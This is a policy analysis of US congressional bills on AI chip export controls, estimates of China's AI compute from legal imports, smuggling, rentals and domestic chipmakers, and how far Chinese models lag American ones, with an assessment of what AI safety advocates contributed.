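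The AI Overwatch Act would treat chip sales more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Congress can stop an arms sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. If chip sales were reviewed similarly, a determined president could usually go ahead with a sale.

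Lawmakers circulated a much stronger version in November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, it would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A president who wanted to sell those chips would first need Congress to change the law. Whether China could get Blackwell chips in two or three years, as Trump suggested it might, would then depend on how the law defined "most advanced" and whether that definition changed as the technology improved.

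The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), it would require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips, and exporters would have to tell the government if someone diverted or tampered with a chip. Tracking would help with a case like Megaspeed's, in which officials suspect that chips left the data centres they were sold to. It wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips wouldn't have moved.

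The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over chip rentals. The department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, but lawyers doubt that existing law lets it treat a rental as an export. Passing the bill would make the rule much harder to challenge in court.

The MATCH Act would require the Commerce and State departments to work with allied suppliers to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversarial countries, Roll Call reported. If an ally didn't impose the controls, the United States would apply its own to that ally's companies. The bill also covers maintenance, according to The Standard, so it could affect machines that Chinese factories already own. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which sells deep ultraviolet lithography machines to China. The Netherlands already blocks sales of the newer extreme ultraviolet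 machines there.

The MATCH Act doesn't restrict Nvidia's sales, but it matters to the dispute about them. Nvidia warns that a ban on its chips would strengthen Huawei, but that can happen only if someone can make Huawei's chips. Banning chip sales and tightening limits on chipmaking tools therefore answers Nvidia's warning better than a ban alone, provided that the Netherlands and Japan cooperate.

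### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act was already in the Senate's defence bill on 9 September 2025, when ARI and American Compass wrote to senators asking them to keep it there. The Senate passed the defence bill on 9 October by 77 votes to 20, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. The vote doesn't show how many senators cared about the amendment, because few would reject a year's defence bill over one provision about chips.

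The House's defence bill had nothing like the GAIN AI Act. When the two versions differ, senior members of both chambers negotiate a single text, and they can easily drop a provision that only one chamber has passed. Supporters introduced the act as a separate bill in the House in late October and in the Senate in early November, so that it wouldn't depend entirely on the defence bill.

Critics doubted that American buyers were short of chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, quoted Michael Kratsios of the White House science office, who had said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Greg Allen, also at CSIS, disagreed. He told Transformer that for every Nvidia chip TSMC had made since 2022, many more customers had been willing to buy one. Any chip that went to China would therefore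 have left a buyer elsewhere without one, usually in the United States.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, offered a third explanation, that long waits might be normal for anyone ordering advanced chips. He also said that a startup that couldn't rent enough computing power from a cloud company hadn't necessarily run into a chip shortage. Brookings added that electricity was holding American companies back more than chips were, and quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who thought power might be the bottleneck. But Jassy also said that "at some point, it may move to chips". By November 2026, Nvidia had a large backlog of orders for its latest products, so Allen seems to have been closer to the truth, at least about the newest chips.

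Brookings had a better objection to the wording of the certificate. An exporter would have to predict a year ahead whether a sale would cause a backlog, and officials could judge that prediction in hindsight. The bill also defined "backlog" by "commercially standard" delivery times, which a cautious company and an ambitious regulator might estimate quite differently.

Brookings also argued that the public notice would lower prices, because a Chinese buyer would negotiate knowing that an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute, and rival chipmakers would learn about the deal. This would cost Nvidia money, but mostly on sales that the bill's supporters wanted to discourage anyway. Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but both had welcomed changes to the bill by then, so the donations don't explain the criticism.

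Howell also complained that the bill had little to do with national security. It would restrict even weakened chips like the H20, and he called it protectionism. Supporters hardly disputed the description. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, told Transformer that the bill was essentially "America First, for AI".

Howell also said that the GAIN AI Act would bring back key features of the diffusion rule. Both favoured American buyers, but the diffusion rule also rationed chips to friendly countries, while the GAIN AI Act applied mainly to adversaries. The comparison helped the bill's opponents because the Trump administration had already rejected the diffusion rule.

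None of the leading AI developers had published a formal statement on the bill by October 2025, even though it would have given them first refusal on chips. Chris MacKenzie of ARI thought they were afraid of Nvidia. "They can move you to the back of the line," he told Transformer. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a company that needed Nvidia's chips would have had good reason to keep quiet.

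White House opposition became public on 20 November, when Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that officials led by David Sacks were urging members of Congress to reject the bill. In early December, lawmakers left the measure out of the final defence bill. The Brookings article appeared on 3 December, too late to have had much effect. White House opposition is a more likely cause of the omission, since Republican leaders controlled both chambers and had little reason to defy Trump for an amendment that the House had never passed.

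Republicans Pete Ricketts, Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick joined three Democrats in introducing the SAFE Chips Act, which aimed to stop Trump from loosening chip export rules. Allen supported the bill because he thought China would try to end its reliance on American technology whatever the United States did. He saw no reason to sell it the means to make that shift "fast and convenient", The Jerusalem Post reported. Trump approved H200 sales a few days later, and according to The Business Times most Republicans stayed quiet.

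The GAIN AI Act didn't become law, but BIS used the idea behind it in its January 2026 H200 rule, which required exporters to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders. The administration can withdraw that requirement whenever it wants, which it couldn't have done if Congress had made it law.

### The second attempt

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026. In March it approved a version of the Chip Security Act with no votes against it. By mid-July it had also approved a version of the MATCH Act, according to *Tech* (2026), a press report that Senator Jim Banks' office republished.

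The House passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, almost entirely along party lines, MeriTalk reported. The vote was on the whole bill rather than on chips, and it was much closer than the Senate's vote the year before. The Senate couldn't agree on its own version of the 2027 bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its defence bill to the full Senate on 15 June. In July, its chairman, Roger Wicker, agreed to put the chip bills into a manager's amendment, a bundle of agreed changes for the full Senate to adopt when it debates the defence bill. Banks's office announced on 14 July that he had secured his bill's place in the Senate's defence bill. Rocco welcomed the news for ARI in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, calling it "a major step forward in protecting America's competitive edge in AI".

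The Senate did not vote on the amendment before the elections. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill passed by the House with the Senate committee's bill, because the full Senate still hadn't passed a version. News reports that the Senate's bill "already includes" the chip measures are a little misleading, since Wicker had agreed to include them but the Senate had not voted for them. Formally, the three bills had advanced less far than the GAIN AI Act had a year earlier.

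The leaders who negotiate a final defence bill can include a provision that neither chamber has passed, if they can find the votes for the whole text. The GAIN AI Act had won a Senate vote but was left out of the final bill. Support from party leaders and the White House therefore mattered more to the chip bills than another Senate vote.

Opponents focused on the negotiators. On 3 September, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders asking them to keep the Chip Security Act out. According to Roll Call, the groups argued that "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology would do harm because foreign buyers would stop trusting it.

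They had some evidence for this, since Beijing already distrusted the H20 and H200, but its suspicions arose without any tracking law. Nvidia also weakened the objection in November, when it told cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-checking tool. That requirement covers only some customers, and Nvidia could drop it, whereas the bill would make tracking a legal duty.

Nvidia and AMD also stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials, according to a Politico report of 29 September relayed by Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The companies wanted the administration to get the chip provisions removed or softened, as it had done with the GAIN AI Act.

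Nvidia had reported that H200 sales to China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, but a law would close off the market for much longer than a licensing decision. Nvidia also profited from overseas data centres that rented its chips to Chinese companies. The Information reported in November that Nvidia had lobbied especially hard against limits on that business, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

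Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington in September to press for a vote. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should set the policy by law and keep it out of talks between the administration, Beijing and technology executives. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the Biden administration had let critical technology flow overseas and that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". His reply left unclear whether Trump would accept the bills.

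### After the elections and the Nvidia crisis

The bills' chances improved greatly on 3 November, when Democrats won control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will take control in January 2027.

Sponsors of all three bills in the Senate package quickly used the Megaspeed scandal to argue for including them in the final text. On 9 November, Banks and Warren jointly urged Congress to "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips". Ricketts cited Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed as a reason to pass the MATCH Act, even though that bill would not have affected the chips Megaspeed bought.

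Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, then said he would work to keep the provisions in the final bill. Mike Johnson, the current Republican Speaker, also supported adding chip restrictions. The Business Times reported that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, called new limits highly probable. None of the three promised to pass every bill in the package.

The election gave both parties a reason to act before January, when any bill Congress hasn't passed expires. Republicans could expect Democrats to write something harsher next year, so they had an incentive to settle the terms while they still held both chambers. If Democrats waited, they would lose the chance to act while many Republicans were angry with Nvidia. Truthout's *Hawks Weaponize Nvidia CEO Scandal to Push Harder Line on China* reported that Paul Heer, a former US intelligence officer for East Asia, expected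 some Republicans to fear Trump less after the election and join Democrats on export controls.

The White House behaved differently this time. Brian Mast said on 9 November that it had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act to stop Chinese companies using American chips in overseas data centres. Administration officials had also given technical advice on the MATCH Act. The Korea Times noted that this fell short of an endorsement, and Trump hadn't spoken in favour of any of the bills.

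It isn't clear how much the White House had changed its mind. The Treasury and the National Security Council were preparing a rule on remote access at the time, and BIS issued it a week later, so the additions may only have written the administration's existing plans into the bill. Officials may also have expected some bill to pass and wanted to influence it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the existing chip restrictions were adequate, which suggests that he, at least, wasn't asking Congress for a permanent ban on sales.

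Trump could veto the defence bill, but Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that the president would have to sign "almost anything" in it because he wanted more defence spending and money for the war with Iran. Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill in January 2021, and Heer thought that enough Republicans might now join Democrats to do it again. It was harder to say whether Trump would pay much attention to what Congress passed.

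BIS would have to carry out all these bills, and both parties say it has too few experts. The Business Times observed that a reluctant executive branch tends to weaken the laws it implements. A ban leaves officials less room to do this than a review does, but they would still decide how hard to look for smuggled chips and how to respond to an ally that refused to stop selling tools.

Huang's appearances in Congress didn't help Nvidia. After House members interviewed him on 1 December, John Moolenaar called for export controls in the defence bill, and Michael McCaul, a former Foreign Affairs Committee chairman, described Nvidia's actions as "borderline treason and espionage". Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, threatened to compel Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. But another Republican, Ted Cruz, said that Huang's reinstatement was "good for America" and that the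 allegations against him seemed to be falling apart.

On the day of the Senate hearing, Marketplace reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. He expected a deal in which Congress gained more control over chips and Trump kept Huang at Nvidia. Steinhauser wanted the bills to pass, so his estimate may have been optimistic.

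Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on the final defence bill. No final text had appeared by 4 December. The three bills were still proposals, and lawmakers were still revising the most important one.

### What safety advocates did for the bills

Safety advocates mostly wrote letters and argued in public, and they did the most for the GAIN AI Act. ARI signed joint letters for it in September and October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund defended it to reporters. In the first letter, ARI and its cosigners asked senators to keep a provision that was already in the Senate's text, so the letters can't be the reason it got there. They may have helped it survive until the Senate vote, while Nvidia and Sacks were both trying to remove it.

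Advocates had less visible influence on the other bills. ARI was among the groups Mast listed as supporters of the AI Overwatch Act. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI also signed FDD Action's joint letter in June 2026, and the following month Wicker agreed to include three bills that matched requests in the letter. The letter may have influenced him, but most of its 22 signatories worked for hawkish or conservative groups, which he had plenty of reason to listen to without ARI.

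No advocate is on record as having drafted any of the six bills. The closest evidence is the Horizon fellow in Banks's office, who may or may not have worked on the GAIN AI Act.

Most of the sponsors would probably have acted without AI safety advocates. Cotton, Ricketts and Moolenaar had their own military reasons for opposing chip sales, and Schumer and Warren could use the issue against Trump. The SAFE Chips Act looks like the clearest case, since senators introduced it in direct response to the H200 plans. The GAIN AI Act is a more doubtful case. Its argument about scarcity was unusual for hawks, who normally talk about China's army, and ARI promoted it heavily. But Banks and Warren both made the argument too, and Banks had good reason to like a bill he could call "America First".

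Advocates can claim even less credit for the change in November. They had been asking for these measures for months, and party leaders began to support them only after the election result and a change in Huang's position. Still, the scandal might have led only to hearings if nobody had already written the bills. Advocates helped keep a package ready for Congress to pass quickly, although the hawks and their staff did at least as much of that work.

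Anthropic was more openly involved than it had been in 2025. Axios reported that it was the notable exception among the AI companies whose trade groups were lobbying against the bills in September, according to Roll Call. In November, Dario Amodei endorsed all three bills in the Senate package. Anthropic's support helped the sponsors because an American AI developer was contradicting the claim that the bills would cripple American AI. It also gave Sacks another reason to say that the company was seeking rules that would hurt its competitors.

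Money is harder to trace to these bills. Anthropic says its $40 million gift to Public First Action is not for elections. The group also campaigns for AI safeguards in general, so at most part of the gift paid for lobbying on chip bills.

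## How far the controls hold back Chinese AI

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, yet their best models are only about four to seven months behind. Supporters of chip controls usually stress the gap in computing power, and opponents stress how little it seems to matter. Neither side knows exactly how many chips Chinese companies have, because the companies smuggle some in and rent others abroad.

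### Estimates of the compute gap

Rhodium Group compares the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use. In its transactional scenario, Chinese companies can rent American chips from American cloud providers. In its strict enforcement scenario, the US government limits rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmakers struggle | In 2030, if they do well |
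|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium expects a muddled policy between these two, so neither row is a forecast. Judging by the table, Chinese factories could matter about as much as American policy by 2030. In December 2025 John Moolenaar proposed holding China's AI compute to 10 percent of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Strict enforcement would meet that limit in 2027, but not in 2030 if Chinese chipmakers did well.

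ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported that the Institute for Progress, which favours tighter controls, puts the US advantage in training compute at about sixteen times. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rhodium, because a country can use its chips for many things besides training.

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which convert every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up China's supply in April 2026:

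| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | How ChinaTalk estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data for Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases and an earlier estimate |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Production and sales figures |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known data centres, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
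| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how much work Chinese chips do. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because this estimate depends heavily on an assumed rate of use. The article calculated that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20 percent of China's chip capacity was in use at any moment. Its plausible range was 10 to 30 percent, which would give a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

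Epoch AI, a San Francisco research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That share looks much lower than ChinaTalk's, but it excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent. Without those two sources, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.4 million, or 7 percent of the world total it used.

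A later estimate from the Institute for Progress is higher, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. The institute made that forecast before BIS restricted remote access in November.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute inside the country. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

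Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced that total for false or failed cases and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Epoch also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000.

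Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up 89 percent of the alleged total. The Supermicro indictment concerns $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors say explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, and imply elsewhere in the indictment that at least half of the servers did. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of the missing processors went to China. It also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and chose 25 percent partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

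Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, working for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk based its estimate on that figure, and Epoch used part of Grunewald and Fist's method.

Trade records offer better confirmation of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is strong evidence of large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but it doesn't show how much was smuggled in total.

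Rented chips are mostly easier to find, because large data centres are hard to hide. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after BIS issued its November rule, puts them at about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk had doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs. The Wall Street Journal's reporting supports ChinaTalk's later view. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that many Chinese labs used data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia to train their models.

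ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how long it delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute. By the end of 2028, the delay grows by a little over a month for each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops. The rule's exemption for systems that recommend content could let a lot of that compute through. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, which runs a huge recommendation system.

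### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

Memory is currently the main obstacle. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, made by stacking memory chips, and Chinese companies have only begun to produce it. Epoch estimates that 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 use a slower kind, and most of the rest use foreign memory from Huawei's stockpile. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

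Manufacturing faults make the shortage worse. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, can use only a fifth of the advanced memory it produces, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that 26 percent of the 7-nanometre-generation chips made by SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, are usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

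Supporters of controls have published similar figures. Chris McGuire, in CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculated that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, its output would fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's. David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced compute as the United States in 2026. Nvidia rated Huawei's prospects more highly. The report it gave the administration, which The Wire China reviewed, forecast that SMIC would be making several million of Huawei's less advanced 910B chips by 2027.

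Jensen Huang has argued that China could simply connect more chips, because it has plenty of energy. Huawei is good at this and plans systems that link 8,192 chips. But it can only link chips it has managed to make, and communication between thousands of chips wastes some of their speed.

Huawei could matter much more within China, though. CEPA's *Who Is Winning the AI Race?* cites an estimate that it could meet half of China's demand for compute by 2028. Epoch thinks Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on very optimistic assumptions about memory. That would be well below what Nvidia will probably make in 2028, but at least thirteen times what Huawei makes now.

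### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model. On that score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models from any country had been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

Chinese models may be catching up. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

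Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further and declared the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March. That figure comes from Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, and people may not notice differences that appear in harder work. The Chinese model Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard in July, but a joint American and British assessment found it well behind the newest American models at cyber tasks, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026).

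The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If American models start improving faster, a Chinese developer that stays six months behind will fall further behind in what its models can do.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

Capability grows more slowly than compute, because a developer has to multiply its compute to get each further step. The Institute for Progress estimated that a sixteenfold compute advantage would put American models about 13 months ahead if Chinese developers couldn't copy those models' outputs. That is a little over three months for each of the four doublings in compute.

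At that rate, Rhodium's figures suggest that strict enforcement would add about three months to the American lead by doubling the compute advantage in 2027. If Chinese chipmakers struggled, an advantage of seventeen times rather than five in 2030 would add almost six months. The two organisations count compute differently, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both evasion and copying. At about three months per doubling, a 24-month lead would require a compute advantage of more than a hundred times, unless AI-assisted research made extra compute much more valuable.

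According to the institute, copying by distillation recovers about half of the 13 months. ChinaTalk reached a similar result, though it knew the institute's work.

Distillation helps because American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes at solving problems through a great deal of trial and error. A Chinese company can instead collect the finished model's answers and train its own model to imitate them. In one study, 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. CNAS (2026) adds that American data centres produce the answers, which leaves Chinese companies' scarce chips free for other jobs.

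The copying has apparently grown. Toner (2026) told senators in April that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million interactions to three Chinese companies. In September Anthropic reported that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic has an interest in publicising this, but OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese companies.

Chinese engineers have also made improvements of their own. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026*, from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, describes these as a response to scarce compute. Chatham House credits DeepSeek for its work on memory management and synthetic data, which is computer-generated training material.

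Finally, China gets around the controls by smuggling and renting chips, which together provide more than two fifths of its compute, according to the Institute for Progress's figures. Renting was mostly legal before November 2026, so the small gap between American and Chinese models is better evidence of what the controls did as they were than of what strict ones could do.

### What DeepSeek's models show

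DeepSeek startled investors in January 2025 by saying it had trained a model comparable to the best American ones for $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The $6 million can't have covered DeepSeek's chips, which Amodei valued at around $1 billion.

Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* lists DeepSeek's chips as 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If an H20 counts as 15 percent of an H100, as ChinaTalk has it, and an H800 counts as a full H100, the chips equal about 24,500 H100s. The H20s and H800s complied with the export rules at the time, so DeepSeek could have bought four fifths of its chips legally.

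DeepSeek's R1 model shows that a talented company can do a lot with tens of thousands of chips, most of them types that the United States had allowed to be sold to China. It's poor evidence that controls can't work, because the controls then in force let DeepSeek buy useful chips. But it counts against any claim that Chinese developers need as much compute as American ones to stay close.

DeepSeek's later experience better supports the case for controls. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. It is now training its next leading model, V5, on Huawei's chips, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. If V5 were trained mostly on those chips and came close to the best American models, the long-term case for controls would be considerably weaker.

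### Separating the controls from everything else

No known study isolates the controls' effect on Chinese AI. A researcher would have to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and money limits those purchases too. Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on China that both export controls and a shortage of capital restrict Chinese developers' compute. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's largest. That ratio of 7.5 is close to Rhodium's compute gap, so much of the gap might remain because of lower spending even if Chinese companies could buy any chip.

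Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Since November, Tencent's president has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow down and updates will be late. Companies have some reason to blame delays on Washington, but smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and companies would be unlikely to pay that much for chips they didn't need.

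The evidence on models is less favourable to the controls. Epoch found that Chinese companies own a shrinking share of the world's AI compute, yet the UK institute now estimates a shorter lag for their models. Rentals, smuggling and distillation have helped the companies catch up a little so far.

The effect on Chinese chipmaking is uncertain as well. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chip production has grown faster as American controls have tightened, but Beijing was subsidising the industry anyway. Local companies do seem to have progressed quickly. They delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

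The effects of the November rule should provide better evidence in 2027. A longer lag would strengthen the case for the controls, especially if smaller developers that depended on rented chips fell furthest behind. The case would be weaker if the lag stayed near six months even though Chinese companies had lost most of their rented compute.

Even then, other changes will make the result harder to interpret. Anthropic says its latest measures have cut the data that Chinese companies harvest from its models by 90 to 99 percent, which could lengthen the lag even if BIS does nothing. American developers are also delaying some models for safety reasons, which could shorten it. Beijing could also admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong at any time.

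## Chip controls compared with the advocates' other routes to the administration

Safety advocates tried to influence the Trump administration in ways besides chip controls. Some joined populist conservatives in trying to stop the federal government from overriding state AI laws, and others worked on government testing of AI models. In 2026, officials also began to worry about the models themselves, whether or not advocates prompted them. Judging the chip campaign requires comparing it with what the same effort could have achieved elsewhere.

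### Four tests for a route

The same four questions apply to each route:

- Uptake: did officials do what the advocates asked?
- Durability: did the result last?
- Safety effect: does it make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely?
- Counterfactual: would it have happened without the advocates?

A route needs a reasonable answer to all four questions. Advocates gain little from a restriction that officials lift after three months or would have imposed anyway. Whether officials would have acted anyway is the hardest question to judge, because an official whom advocates persuaded may sign the same rule as one who already agreed with them.

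The comparison must also count only what the administration itself took up. A vote in Congress may matter more than a promise from the White House, but it doesn't show that the advocates influenced the White House.

### Chip controls

Chip controls looked like a promising route at the start of 2025. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* noted that people expected the second Trump administration to tighten them. According to Phenomenal World (2025), no large technology company dared to suggest giving China access to the best American hardware when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy that March.

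By October the national security hawks were losing their influence over the administration, just when the advocates had joined them. Leicht's essay on AI politics, *The Devil You Know*, described an "atrophied national security community far out of favour with the admin".

The administration's record on the advocates' requests is mixed. It restricted the H20 and reversed itself three months later. It withdrew the diffusion rule that Anthropic wanted to keep, and it approved the H200. But it never let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, and its November 2026 rule limited remote access. By early December that rule had been in effect for only about two weeks, so it is unknown whether it will last.

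The controls' effect on safety is indirect. By available estimates, strict enforcement might add about three months to the American lead in 2027, but the controls don't require American companies to spend that time on safety. The case that the advocates changed the outcome is also weak, because hawks wanted nearly everything the advocates asked for. If an early draft of the rules contained a threshold or definition that ARI or the Institute for Progress had proposed and no hawkish group had, the advocates would have a good claim to credit for it.

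### The fight over state AI laws

Federal pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Safety advocates had opposed the moratorium alongside populist conservatives, who had their own reasons for distrusting the technology companies.

Leicht thinks the "tech right", the investors and technologists around Trump, gave up early. In his account, they were strongest on subjects few voters noticed, and once the moratorium attracted attention they could see it was likely to lose. He listed jobs and child safety, but not catastrophic risk, as the AI issues that mattered most to ordinary politics at the time.

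The administration then pursued the same aim, first by executive action. A December 2025 executive order set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied it to federal grants, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In January the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge such laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would pre-empt some of them. This route failed to bring the advocates closer to the administration.

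It did better in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was still rewriting a bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, in November 2026. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Those requirements are much closer to Amodei's requests than anything in the chip bills. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

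The 2025 vote may have made that kind of bargain possible. Companies that want one national rule have a reason to accept safety requirements in exchange, but only while states remain free to write their own rules. Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, were recommending such a trade by October 2025.

Safety advocates deserve little credit for the vote itself, since the moratorium would have lost even if a third of the Senate had switched sides. But the contest may have been closer than the vote suggests, because senators tend to abandon a proposal once they expect it to fail. Counts from the preceding weeks of how senators planned to vote, and testimony from the first Republicans to turn against the moratorium about who persuaded them, would show whether advocates mattered.

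### Testing and standards

The Biden administration created a small division in the Commerce Department to test AI models. The Trump administration kept it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it work under the July 2025 AI Action Plan. Ball was the plan's organising author, according to an interview with him in Statecraft.

Leicht thought the plan "genuinely delivers on some safety-relevant topics", though not enough for safety advocates. The Wilson Center later found that, by 27 August 2026, agencies had produced a finished public result for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Another nine were in progress, and the center couldn't verify the remaining 33.

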